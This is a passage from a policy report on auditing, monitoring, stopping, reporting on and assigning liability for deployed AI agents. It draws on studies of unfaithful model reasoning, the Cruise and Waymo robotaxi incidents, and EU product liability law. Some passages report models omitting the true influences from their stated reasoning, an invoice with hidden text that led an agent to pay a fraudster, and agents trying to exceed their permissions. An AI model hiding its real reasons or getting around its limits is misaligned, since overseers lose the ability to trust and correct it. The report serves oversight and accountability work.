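| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who had only the final answers would have missed the hint in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% if she also had the reasoning text. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 20% to 95%, depending on the model.

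These figures depend heavily on how researchers detect a mention. Young's keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but it also counts responses that repeat the word "professor" without saying that the professor's view affected the answer. A companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), rated 69.7% or 82.6% of responses as faithful, depending on the automated method used. The exact rate is uncertain, but all of these studies found omissions. An omission can be a legal problem for a lender. If an agent writes "short credit history" when the applicant's address influenced the refusal, a notice based on that text would be false.

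Stated decisions are much more reliable than stated reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker and stated each decision in a fixed field before acting. Their actions contradicted the stated decision 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. When Wang instead extracted the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rate for two of the models rose to 22–26%, largely because the text mentioned several options.

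However, the decisions did not always follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule to raise whenever that chance was above about 22%, but then only called. About a third of the model's mistakes that Wang could classify were of this kind. A company should therefore log each decision in a fixed field and treat the explanation as a lead to investigate.

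A better way to find out why an agent acted is to rerun it with one input changed. If the payments agent pays a fraudster in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 1 of 20 with the hidden text removed from the invoice, the text very probably caused the payment. This method requires the exact inputs and the same version of the model, and it may still fail. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one such attempt with a simulated bank agent. The harmful action did not recur in two runs with the suspicious text or in two without it, so the runs did not show whether the text had any effect.

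### Five controls in a live lending system

Guda and colleagues describe a system of agents that checks the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product, as US law requires. It resolved about four in five cases the same day, whereas the earlier process typically took two to three days. From this work they derive five controls:

1. Every step in a case carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools that its task allows.
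3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the version approved and in force at the time.
4. The model receives only selected fields, after software has removed personal details or replaced them with codes.
5. An auditor can reconstruct the whole basis of a decision from the case number alone.

A program checks each case before the decision takes effect. It fetches every event with that case number and looks for gaps in the sequence, such as a missing event 7 between events 6 and 8. It then checks the permissions, the policy version, the redactions and the decision. The paper's main theorem is that the program returns "complete" if and only if all five controls hold. If it returns anything else, the case goes to a person.

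The theorem rests on five assumptions. Every tool call and model call must pass through the software that checks and logs it. The log must contain every field that the program tests. The sources it relies on, such as the list of permissions, must be correct. The redaction software must run where the law allows the data to be, and any alteration of the log must be detectable.

Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the program tests the same five conditions. The assumptions are more useful to an auditor than the proof, because they show her what to check. Guda and colleagues think the most important failure in practice is a tool call that bypasses the logging software. The theorem shows only that someone can reconstruct a decision, not that the decision was right.

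The most serious of the live system's three failures began when the lender dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. Nobody had yet signed off the new policy for the agent's use, so the agent kept applying the old one until internal audit noticed. Each case could have had a perfect record, because the old version was still marked as approved. The paper is inconsistent about whether the sign-off step caused this delay or was introduced in response to it. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to people whenever a new policy is waiting for approval.

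The tools also kept logs without case numbers, so an auditor who started from a refused applicant couldn't find the calls behind the refusal. Engineers had to change and retest every tool. About one in nine applicants lacked the second contact channel, such as a working email address, that the login required. These applicants never entered the automated process, so even a complete log of its cases would reveal little about them. The lender's records are confidential, and outsiders can't check any of these results.

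### A 30% figure with no study behind it

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reports that all the agent frameworks in one evaluation "lose at least 30% of causal audit evidence" in normal operation. Chu attributes this finding to "Garcia et al.", but the numbered reference is to *Agent Audit* (2026) by Zhang, Nian and Zhao.

That paper presents a program that scans an agent's code and settings for security flaws before anyone runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. They did not test how much evidence an agent's logs preserve. The 30% figure doesn't appear to come from any other study, so companies and regulators shouldn't rely on it.

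Such a figure would also be hard to produce, because researchers would need to compare the logs with a complete record of which steps depended on which others. *AgentTrails* (2026), a project that reconstructs these dependencies, notes that no benchmark with known correct answers exists.

The general concern that logs lose causal links is better supported. *AgentLoupe* (2026) explains that some tools record prompts, responses and declared tool calls, while others record what programs do on the computer but not the prompts that led to it. If an agent schedules a program to run overnight, an auditor may find the request in one log and the program's network connection in another, with nothing to connect them.

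### A log for one disputed payment

Suppose the payments agent pays a $640 plumbing bill, and a week later the plumber says the money hasn't arrived. The invoice didn't include an account number, and the bank's directory of payees lists two firms called Harris Plumbing. The agent paid the wrong one. The customer has signed a mandate that sets the agent's limits.

| Entry | Time | What it records | What it establishes |
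|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Agent release 4.2, with the dated version of its foundation model | Which version ran |
| 2 | 09:00:01 | The mandate, still valid: bills up to $800, ask if more than one payee fits | Instructions and permissions |
| 3 | 09:00:04 | Full text of the invoice, saved as input 1 | What the agent perceived |
| 4 | 09:00:06 | Search of the bank's directory for "Harris Plumbing" | What it did |
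| **5 (decisive)** | 09:00:07 | The directory's full reply, saved as input 2: one account, ending 2093, and "total matches: 2" | What it perceived |
| 6 | 09:00:09 | The agent's note: "Payee matches invoice. Source: input 2" | Its stated reason |
| 7 | 09:00:10 | The payment software's check: amount within the limit, payee in the directory | Which permissions the software enforced |
| 8 | 09:00:11 | Order to pay $640 to the account ending 2093 | What it did |
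| 9 | 09:00:12 | The bank's confirmation and payment reference | The result |

Entry 5 shows that the directory reported two matches and the agent paid without asking, which suggests that the company that built the agent is at fault. If the directory had returned one account with no sign of another, the fault would lie mainly with the bank's directory. Without entry 5, the rest of the log fits both explanations. Repeating the search a week later may not help, because the directory may have changed.

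The agent's behaviour can't reliably fill this gap. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 36 older agents requests that matched two records. When the search returned only the first record, the agents acted on it in 79% of runs. They still did so in 54% of runs when the search also reported a total of two, and in 20% when it listed both. If both explanations for the plumbing payment were equally likely beforehand, learning that an older agent paid would raise the probability that the directory gave no warning only from 50% to 59%. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never acted when the search reported two matches, so the same payment by one of them would be much stronger evidence that the directory gave no warning. Entry 1 matters as well because the strength of this evidence depends on the model.

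If someone exports the log without the table that links each label to a document, readers can't tell which document "input 2" in entry 6 refers to. Yun and colleagues studied 64 cases from simulated bank agents, 28 of which required such a link. When they withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source without support in 26 of the 28 cases, and its guess was right in 22 of them. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors in any of the 64 cases, with or without the table, so companies should use ordinary code for this step. Even a correct link shows only which source the agent cited, not what caused its choice.

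The company that keeps the log may have a reason to alter it. A common protection is to store a hash with each entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an entry would then change its hash and every later one. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay when paying a bill.

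### Privacy, secrecy and records held by others

A log detailed enough to settle the plumbing dispute also contains the customer's address, and the renewal agent's log would contain whole medical conversations. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. People can ask companies to delete their data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A company can therefore justify keeping payment logs for disputes, but not keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful.

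Deleting logs as soon as the law allows is risky too. A patient may discover the harm from a wrongly renewed prescription long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. One compromise is to store sensitive text separately, delete it on schedule and keep only its hash. Anyone who still has the original invoice could then prove that the agent read that exact text, but nobody could recover the text from the hash. The company should also stop deleting records related to a case as soon as somebody complains.

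More logging doesn't necessarily help the person harmed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that record-keeping can increase surveillance while the people affected still can't see the records. The unpaid plumber, for example, is not a customer of the agent's company, and perhaps not of the bank either, and may have no right to see entry 5 in the log.

Developers often treat an agent's instructions as a trade secret, and some model suppliers provide only a summary of its reasoning. Losing the full reasoning matters less than losing the inputs, because an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted. The instructions matter more than the reasoning because they show whether the developer told the agent to ask about duplicate names. An independent examiner could read the instructions in confidence and report only on that point. Courts have their own rules for ordering disclosure.

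A supplier may also delete its records before a dispute begins. The company that deploys the agent should therefore save its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the design of the logs to developers, and their configuration and protection to deployers. If several agents work together, the operator of the system that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

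That works for a bank that coordinates five agents of its own. But if a customer's agent asks a bank's agent to pay a supplier's agent, there may be no coordinator, and each company may log only its own part. Nian and colleagues describe how an auditor can then see the last agent's action but not the request that started it. The companies could agree to pass one case number with every request, as Guda's lender did internally. Each would keep its own records confidential, and an auditor could at least tell which company held the missing entry.

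## Monitoring agents in service, stopping them and reporting incidents

A log helps an auditor work out afterwards why an agent did harm. To limit the harm, the company has to notice the problem while the agent is still running and stop the agent without creating a new danger. Regulators need to hear about failures too, but most reporting rules cover only crashes, serious injuries and large disruptions.

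### What to watch

| Signal | Renewal agent | Payments agent | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Patients who go to hospital soon after a renewal | Payments that customers or payees dispute | Crashes and injuries |
| Near misses | A pharmacist spots a dangerous renewal before handing over the tablets | A fraudulent payment fails because the account is closed | The car brakes hard and just misses a cyclist |
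| Actions outside the operating limits | It tries to renew a drug that isn't on the list | It tries to pay more than the customer allows | It enters a closed lane |
| Drift, a gradual change in cases or behaviour | It refuses a growing share of requests | More of its payments go to new payees | It asks for remote help more often |

Outcomes matter most, but serious harm is rare and may take weeks to appear. Near misses are more common, so they give an earlier warning. A company should investigate even one attempt by an agent to act outside its limits, including one that software blocked, because the agent may later find a way around the block.

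Drift is harder to recognise because some variation is normal. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 300 requests a week and refuses 28% of them, as Doctronic's system did in its first months. The clinic should expect about 84 refusals a week, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 23. A week with 120 refusals needs an explanation, such as a changed model or a sicker group of patients.

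Alerts must also be rare enough for staff to take them seriously. If a company tracks 50 measures and investigates every result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it will have two or three false alarms a week. At the stricter threshold in the clinic example, it would have about one every seven weeks.

### How much harm an agent can do before someone stops it

The harm an agent does before it stops is roughly its action rate times the average harm per action times the time people take to detect the problem and halt it.

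Suppose a fault makes the payments agent send $500 to the wrong account 12 times a minute. An alert reaches an employee after seven minutes, she takes two more to confirm the problem, and the stop takes another minute to work. Over those 10 minutes, the customer loses 12 × $500 × 10 = $60,000.

Suppose the bank's payment software enforces a cap of $2,000 a day. It blocks the fifth payment, about 20 seconds after the first, and the customer loses $2,000 that day however slowly the employee reacts. But if nobody notices the fault for 30 days, the loss is $60,000 again. The cap also applies to each customer separately, so if the same fault affects 1,000 customers, they could lose $2 million on the first day. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total its agents can pay.

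A fault that affects only some actions can do as much damage as one that affects all of them, because it is harder to notice. If 1 payment in 50 goes to the wrong account, the average harm per payment falls to $10. The errors then cost $1,200 over ten minutes, but $57,600 if nobody notices for eight hours.

### Stopping without causing a new danger

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. If a robotaxi stops in the road, a driver approaching it at 65 miles per hour needs about 100 metres to react and brake. A patient whose prescriptions are renewed by an agent may run out of a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. An agent moving a customer's $50,000 from one fund to another may stop after the sale but before the purchase. If the market then rises by 2%, the customer misses a gain of $1,000.

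Engineers call the goal of a safe vehicle stop a "minimal risk condition", which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The UN's term, "mitigated risk condition", means much the same. Which stop carries the least risk depends on what the car can still do. A car that can still steer should usually move out of traffic, while one that can't may have to stop in its lane.

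Medicine and finance have no standard equivalent, but the same reasoning suggests one for each agent.

| Agent | A safe stopped state |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi | It is parked out of traffic, the passengers can get out, and remote staff are talking to them |
| Renewal agent | It issues nothing more, and a doctor handles pending requests, starting with the patients who will run out first |
| Payments agent | It pays no new payees, bills the customer has already approved still go out, and she gets a list of the rest |
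| Trading agent | It opens no new positions, the broker cancels its unexecuted orders, and a trader completes or reverses half-finished trades |

When an automated insulin pump loses its glucose readings, it typically returns to a preset rate of insulin instead of cutting off the supply. In trading, the kill function that EU rules require cancels only unexecuted orders, so someone still has to deal with the trades that have already gone through.

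Operators should be able to stop an agent without relying on it to follow instructions. A bank can withdraw the agent's credentials, which works even if the agent misreads an instruction to stop. A robotaxi company also needs a way to stop its whole fleet gradually. If 3,000 cars halted where they were, they would block ambulances and junctions, so most should finish their trips and then take no new ones.

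### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise's most damaging accident involved a car that was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

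Pulling over is often the right response to a side impact with another car, but it is dangerous when a person may be under the vehicle. The software should therefore have kept the car still until it could rule that out.

In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise employees played a video that included the dragging but didn't mention it aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger and the incomplete disclosure. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November.

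A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. In 2024, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. These penalties were small for a company of its size, and losing the permits hurt it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

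### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's filings describe the faults in some detail, but similar incidents have continued after the repairs. In a US vehicle recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update, and the cars can often stay in service.

A software update led to the school bus recall of December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The update, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing.

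Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions. In the formula for harm before a stop, the time to detect and halt was 56 days. Waymo could have shortened that time by keeping the cars off school routes as soon as it understood the cause.

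On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). They don't necessarily prove that the fix failed, because the cars may have passed school buses for other reasons. The Austin car in January, for example, drove on because a remote employee gave a wrong answer.

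The construction-zone incidents followed a similar pattern. The table draws on Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and on later news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
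| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, decided on a recall in June and returned to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight more incidents | Waymo kept its freeway service running |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes three more times | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide |

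Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the school bus fault, too, a rule that was sensible in most situations overrode a more important one.

The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Before the ban, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). That car drove briefly onto the shoulder (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

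Waymo's ban from California freeways will last until the company shows that its corrections work. The DMV has set no timetable, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with people behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent fix yet, so the cars stay off freeways. The second concerns people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

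Waymo reacted faster to a flooded road. It changed its operations on 20 April, the same day an empty Waymo car met a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall for that fault came in May and covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

### How a fleet's fault differs from one driver's error

Waymo's cars share the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others. Human drivers differ more, and when one misreads a row of cones, the next may well read them correctly. Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May. Counting these as independent errors would miss the main danger, which is that more cars would probably have made the same mistake.

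A fleet also regularly encounters very rare situations. In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would cover that distance in one to ten months, while an American who drives 13,500 miles a year would take at least 740 years.

Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, whereas thousands of human drivers would each have to learn to avoid the same mistake. But an inadequate fix reaches every car too. A citation can make a human driver more careful, while a robotaxi's behaviour changes only if the company changes its software or operations. Regulators therefore need to act on the whole fleet, as California did when it restricted the use of one type of road.

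The ban was reasonable, even though the closed-lane incidents caused no injuries. Waymo could object that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers and that some passengers will now take riskier rides. But a low average crash rate does little to reassure a road worker if every car may misread the same closure, and the June repair had not ended the incidents. California also left the cars on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence of their safety comes from.

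### What companies have to report

NHTSA's main source of crash data on automated vehicles is a standing order first issued in 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires the companies it names to report serious crashes within five days. These include crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. For driverless systems, they also include crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000 or the driverless car hit something. Failing to report properly can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

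The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But the order does not cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. Media reports prompted the original investigation, according to the heading of the document that opened it, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

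Companies must separately report any safety defect they identify, but identifying one can take months. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on industry. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Requiring companies to report every hard stop would produce too much data, but a short list of violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road, would be much less of a burden and would have covered most of Waymo's recent problems.

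The other sectors also set their reporting thresholds by severity.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US bank incident rule | Damage to a computer system or its data that materially disrupts the bank, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank decides that the incident qualifies |
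| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major technology incidents at financial firms, judged by factors such as customers affected, duration and cost | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery, with fuller reports later |

DORA may require a firm to combine incidents that recur within six months with the same apparent cause and report them as one major incident. This suits agents better than the US rule, because a software fault may do little harm each time it occurs.

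### How poorly device reports capture AI faults

Reports to the FDA go into a public database called MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of AI safety in healthcare, discusses 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses. Near misses are normally more common than injuries, so the low share suggests that most went unreported. The review also found no reliable estimate of how often AI devices cause harm, partly because the reports don't include how many times people used each device.

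In a 2024 study of 429 reports on AI devices, Handley, Krevat and colleagues judged 25% to be possibly related to the AI, while another 35% contained too little information to tell. The coding system also makes it harder to establish whether AI was involved. It has 27 top-level categories of device problem, and according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, one of them covers both ordinary programs and AI systems.

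*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that researchers have examined biased training data much more closely than this reporting system. The system suits a pump that breaks, because a nurse can see that it has stopped. If an AI device confidently misses a tumour, there is no visible fault, and the doctor may never learn of the error. Hospitals have some duty to report, but ordinary doctors' offices don't.

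### Failures that nobody has to report

None of these rules would generally require a report in the following cases:

- A robotaxi enters a closed lane, and the workers jump clear.
- The renewal agent wrongly renews a drug, and a pharmacist catches the error. If the agent isn't regulated as a device, the FDA's reporting rules don't apply even when a patient is hurt.
- The loan-servicing agent wrongly refuses 300 payment holidays while the bank's systems run normally.
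- An outside company's payments agent sends $640 to the wrong plumber.
- An agent repeatedly tries to exceed its permissions, and software blocks it each time.

California police can now issue a notice to a driverless car, but only when an officer sees it break a traffic law. British financial firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know, though they judge for themselves what that includes. The new UN driving regulations will require reports of significant occurrences in countries that apply them.

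Few incidents with autonomous agents in medicine or banking are public. Utah's early results don't show how an agent performs on its own, because doctors were still approving Doctronic's renewals. In one documented financial case, from March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel of a cryptocurrency AI agent called AIXBT and made it send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. That transfer was visible on a public blockchain, but a bank could refund a similar loss without telling anyone outside the bank. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents in these sectors rarely fail.

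Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the US have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that staff report promptly. A similar system for AI agents could collect near misses such as blocked payments and intercepted prescriptions. It should not replace mandatory reports of serious harm, because that is what companies have the strongest reason to hide.

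## Deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm

An injured person usually has to make a legal claim to get compensation, even if the accident has been reported to a regulator. Most claims depend on what someone knew, did or failed to do, which is hard to prove if an agent acted by itself.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Under fault liability, or negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. Suppose the payments agent sends a customer's rent to a stranger. The customer can easily prove her loss, but lack of care is harder to prove because she has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and experts don't yet agree on how much testing an agent needs.

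In a product liability claim, the claimant often has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. An engineer can compare a cracked brake disc with a sound one, but a driving network that overlooks a cyclist may be exactly the network its maker meant to release, with no sound version for comparison. US claimants who allege a design defect often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which for a network could mean proving that different training would have prevented the crash. US courts also disagree about whether software by itself is a product.

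An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't at fault. If a bank clerk carelessly pays the wrong person, the customer can claim against the bank. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a legal wrong for which the bank would be liable. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the customer has to find a human who was careless, such as the manager who set the agent's limits.

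Regulators can also penalise a firm for breaking a rule, and some can order it to compensate customers. If the rule requires a result, the regulator only has to show that the firm didn't achieve it. If the rule instead requires reasonable steps, as Britain's rules for senior managers do, the regulator has to show what the firm should have done about agent behaviour that nobody expected.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kind of harm an agent causes has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it comes about. This answers a defendant who might argue that an agent's mistake was too strange for anyone to foresee. For example, a developer needn't have foreseen that its agent would confuse two plumbers with the same name, because everyone knows that payment software can pay the wrong person. The argument is convincing for familiar harms, though the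 claimant still has to prove carelessness and causation.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract that a lawyer signs with a client's authority, for example, binds the client. An AI model can't enter into such a relationship, own money to pay damages or be sued, so courts generally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it.

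After its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The same year, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that an AI vendor had acted as an employer's agent. As Blycha and colleagues describe the case, the alleged agent was the vendor company, not its screening software.

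The difference between software and a human agent matters when software exceeds its instructions. A principal can often disown a contract that her human agent had no authority to make, and the other party may then have a claim against the agent. If the agent is software, the other party has nobody else to claim against. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a UN model law on automated contracts therefore holds the user to the transaction unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. For example, a seller should realise that an order of 400 boilers for a two-bedroom flat was unintended, and could hardly insist on payment.

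### Does a regulated firm answer for its AI's unexpected acts?

Reed and colleagues (July 2026) ask whether regulation can still hold a firm responsible when its AI does something the firm neither wanted nor expected. They start from the premise that regulation makes firms responsible because firms can foresee and control the risks of what they do. This premise describes duties of care well, but it fits rules that require a result less well, since a firm can break those rules without having foreseen anything.

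Reed and colleagues then argue that autonomous AI weakens both foresight and control. An agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, may act differently next time and can't reliably explain its reasons. But a firm can control an agent without predicting what it will do. For example, a bank's payment software can block anything above $2,000, even if the bank doesn't know why an agent might try to pay $90,000. Reed and colleagues partly accept this, concluding that firms must restrict an agent by technical means as well as review its decisions.

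Another premise is that nobody in the supply chain has both knowledge and control. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know the weaknesses. But carmakers also buy parts they can't fully inspect, and the law still holds them responsible, partly because they can refuse a part. A small clinic has far less power to demand information from an AI supplier, so the premise is strongest for small deployers.

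Reed and colleagues nevertheless find that autonomy is no defence when a rule requires a particular result. The Dutch tax authority tried this defence after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument because the tax authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output. The case supports their conclusion, but it didn't involve an agent that acts, because the system only scored people.

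In practice, regulators tend to soften even these strict duties by being lenient with firms that follow official guidance. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as close to due diligence. They also identify a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring produces evidence against the firm and a firm that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators could counter this by treating poor monitoring as a breach in its own right.

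Where a rule demands only reasonable care, the paper proposes asking whether the AI performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Courts could use expert witnesses to apply this test, but it isn't clear what they should compare. Suppose a renewal agent makes fewer errors than doctors overall but misses a sign of bleeding that any doctor would notice. It would pass if the court compared averages, but a court hearing a negligence claim normally considers only the patient who was harmed, and on that basis the agent would fail.

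Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated firms, funded the research. But the paper recommends bringing AI suppliers further within regulation, so the funding doesn't seem to have biased it in their favour.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to claim for injuries and property damage. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording covered only products marketed after that date, but a correction in May 2026 added the day itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

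Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A robotaxi company that builds cars only for its own service also counts as a manufacturer.

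Under the text from the Council of the European Union, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

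The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The absence of legally required logs can count as such a failure.

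If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is this difficult. If a robotaxi swerved into a wall on an empty road, the passenger wouldn't need to find the fault in the AI, because the court could treat the swerve as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The company could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that someone had smashed a sensor.

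Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update and they still control the product. A robotaxi company is liable, for example, for a defect that it introduces in an overnight update. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. A clinic that added blood thinners to the renewal agent's drug list against the developer's instructions might be liable as its manufacturer.

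A manufacturer can also argue that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew. Arguing only that AI is unpredictable should fail, because researchers have published many examples of agents behaving unexpectedly. The defence might succeed if no known test could have revealed the specific failure. Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany is keeping it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

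The law firm found that only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer, and that five had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its bill in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A directive generally can't create duties for private companies until a country puts it into national law, so people injured in countries that are late may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

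### What the withdrawn AI liability proposal leaves open

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial loss, and businesses can't claim at all. If the payments agent sends €600 to the wrong plumber, or the loan-servicing agent wrongly refuses a payment holiday, the customer has no claim under the directive.

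In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

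National law therefore still mostly governs liability outside the product rules, as Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* explains. EU equality law already eases the burden of proof for some victims of discrimination, so the gap in protection is widest for people who have only lost money. The proposal would have closed only part of that gap, because they would usually still have had to prove the company's fault.

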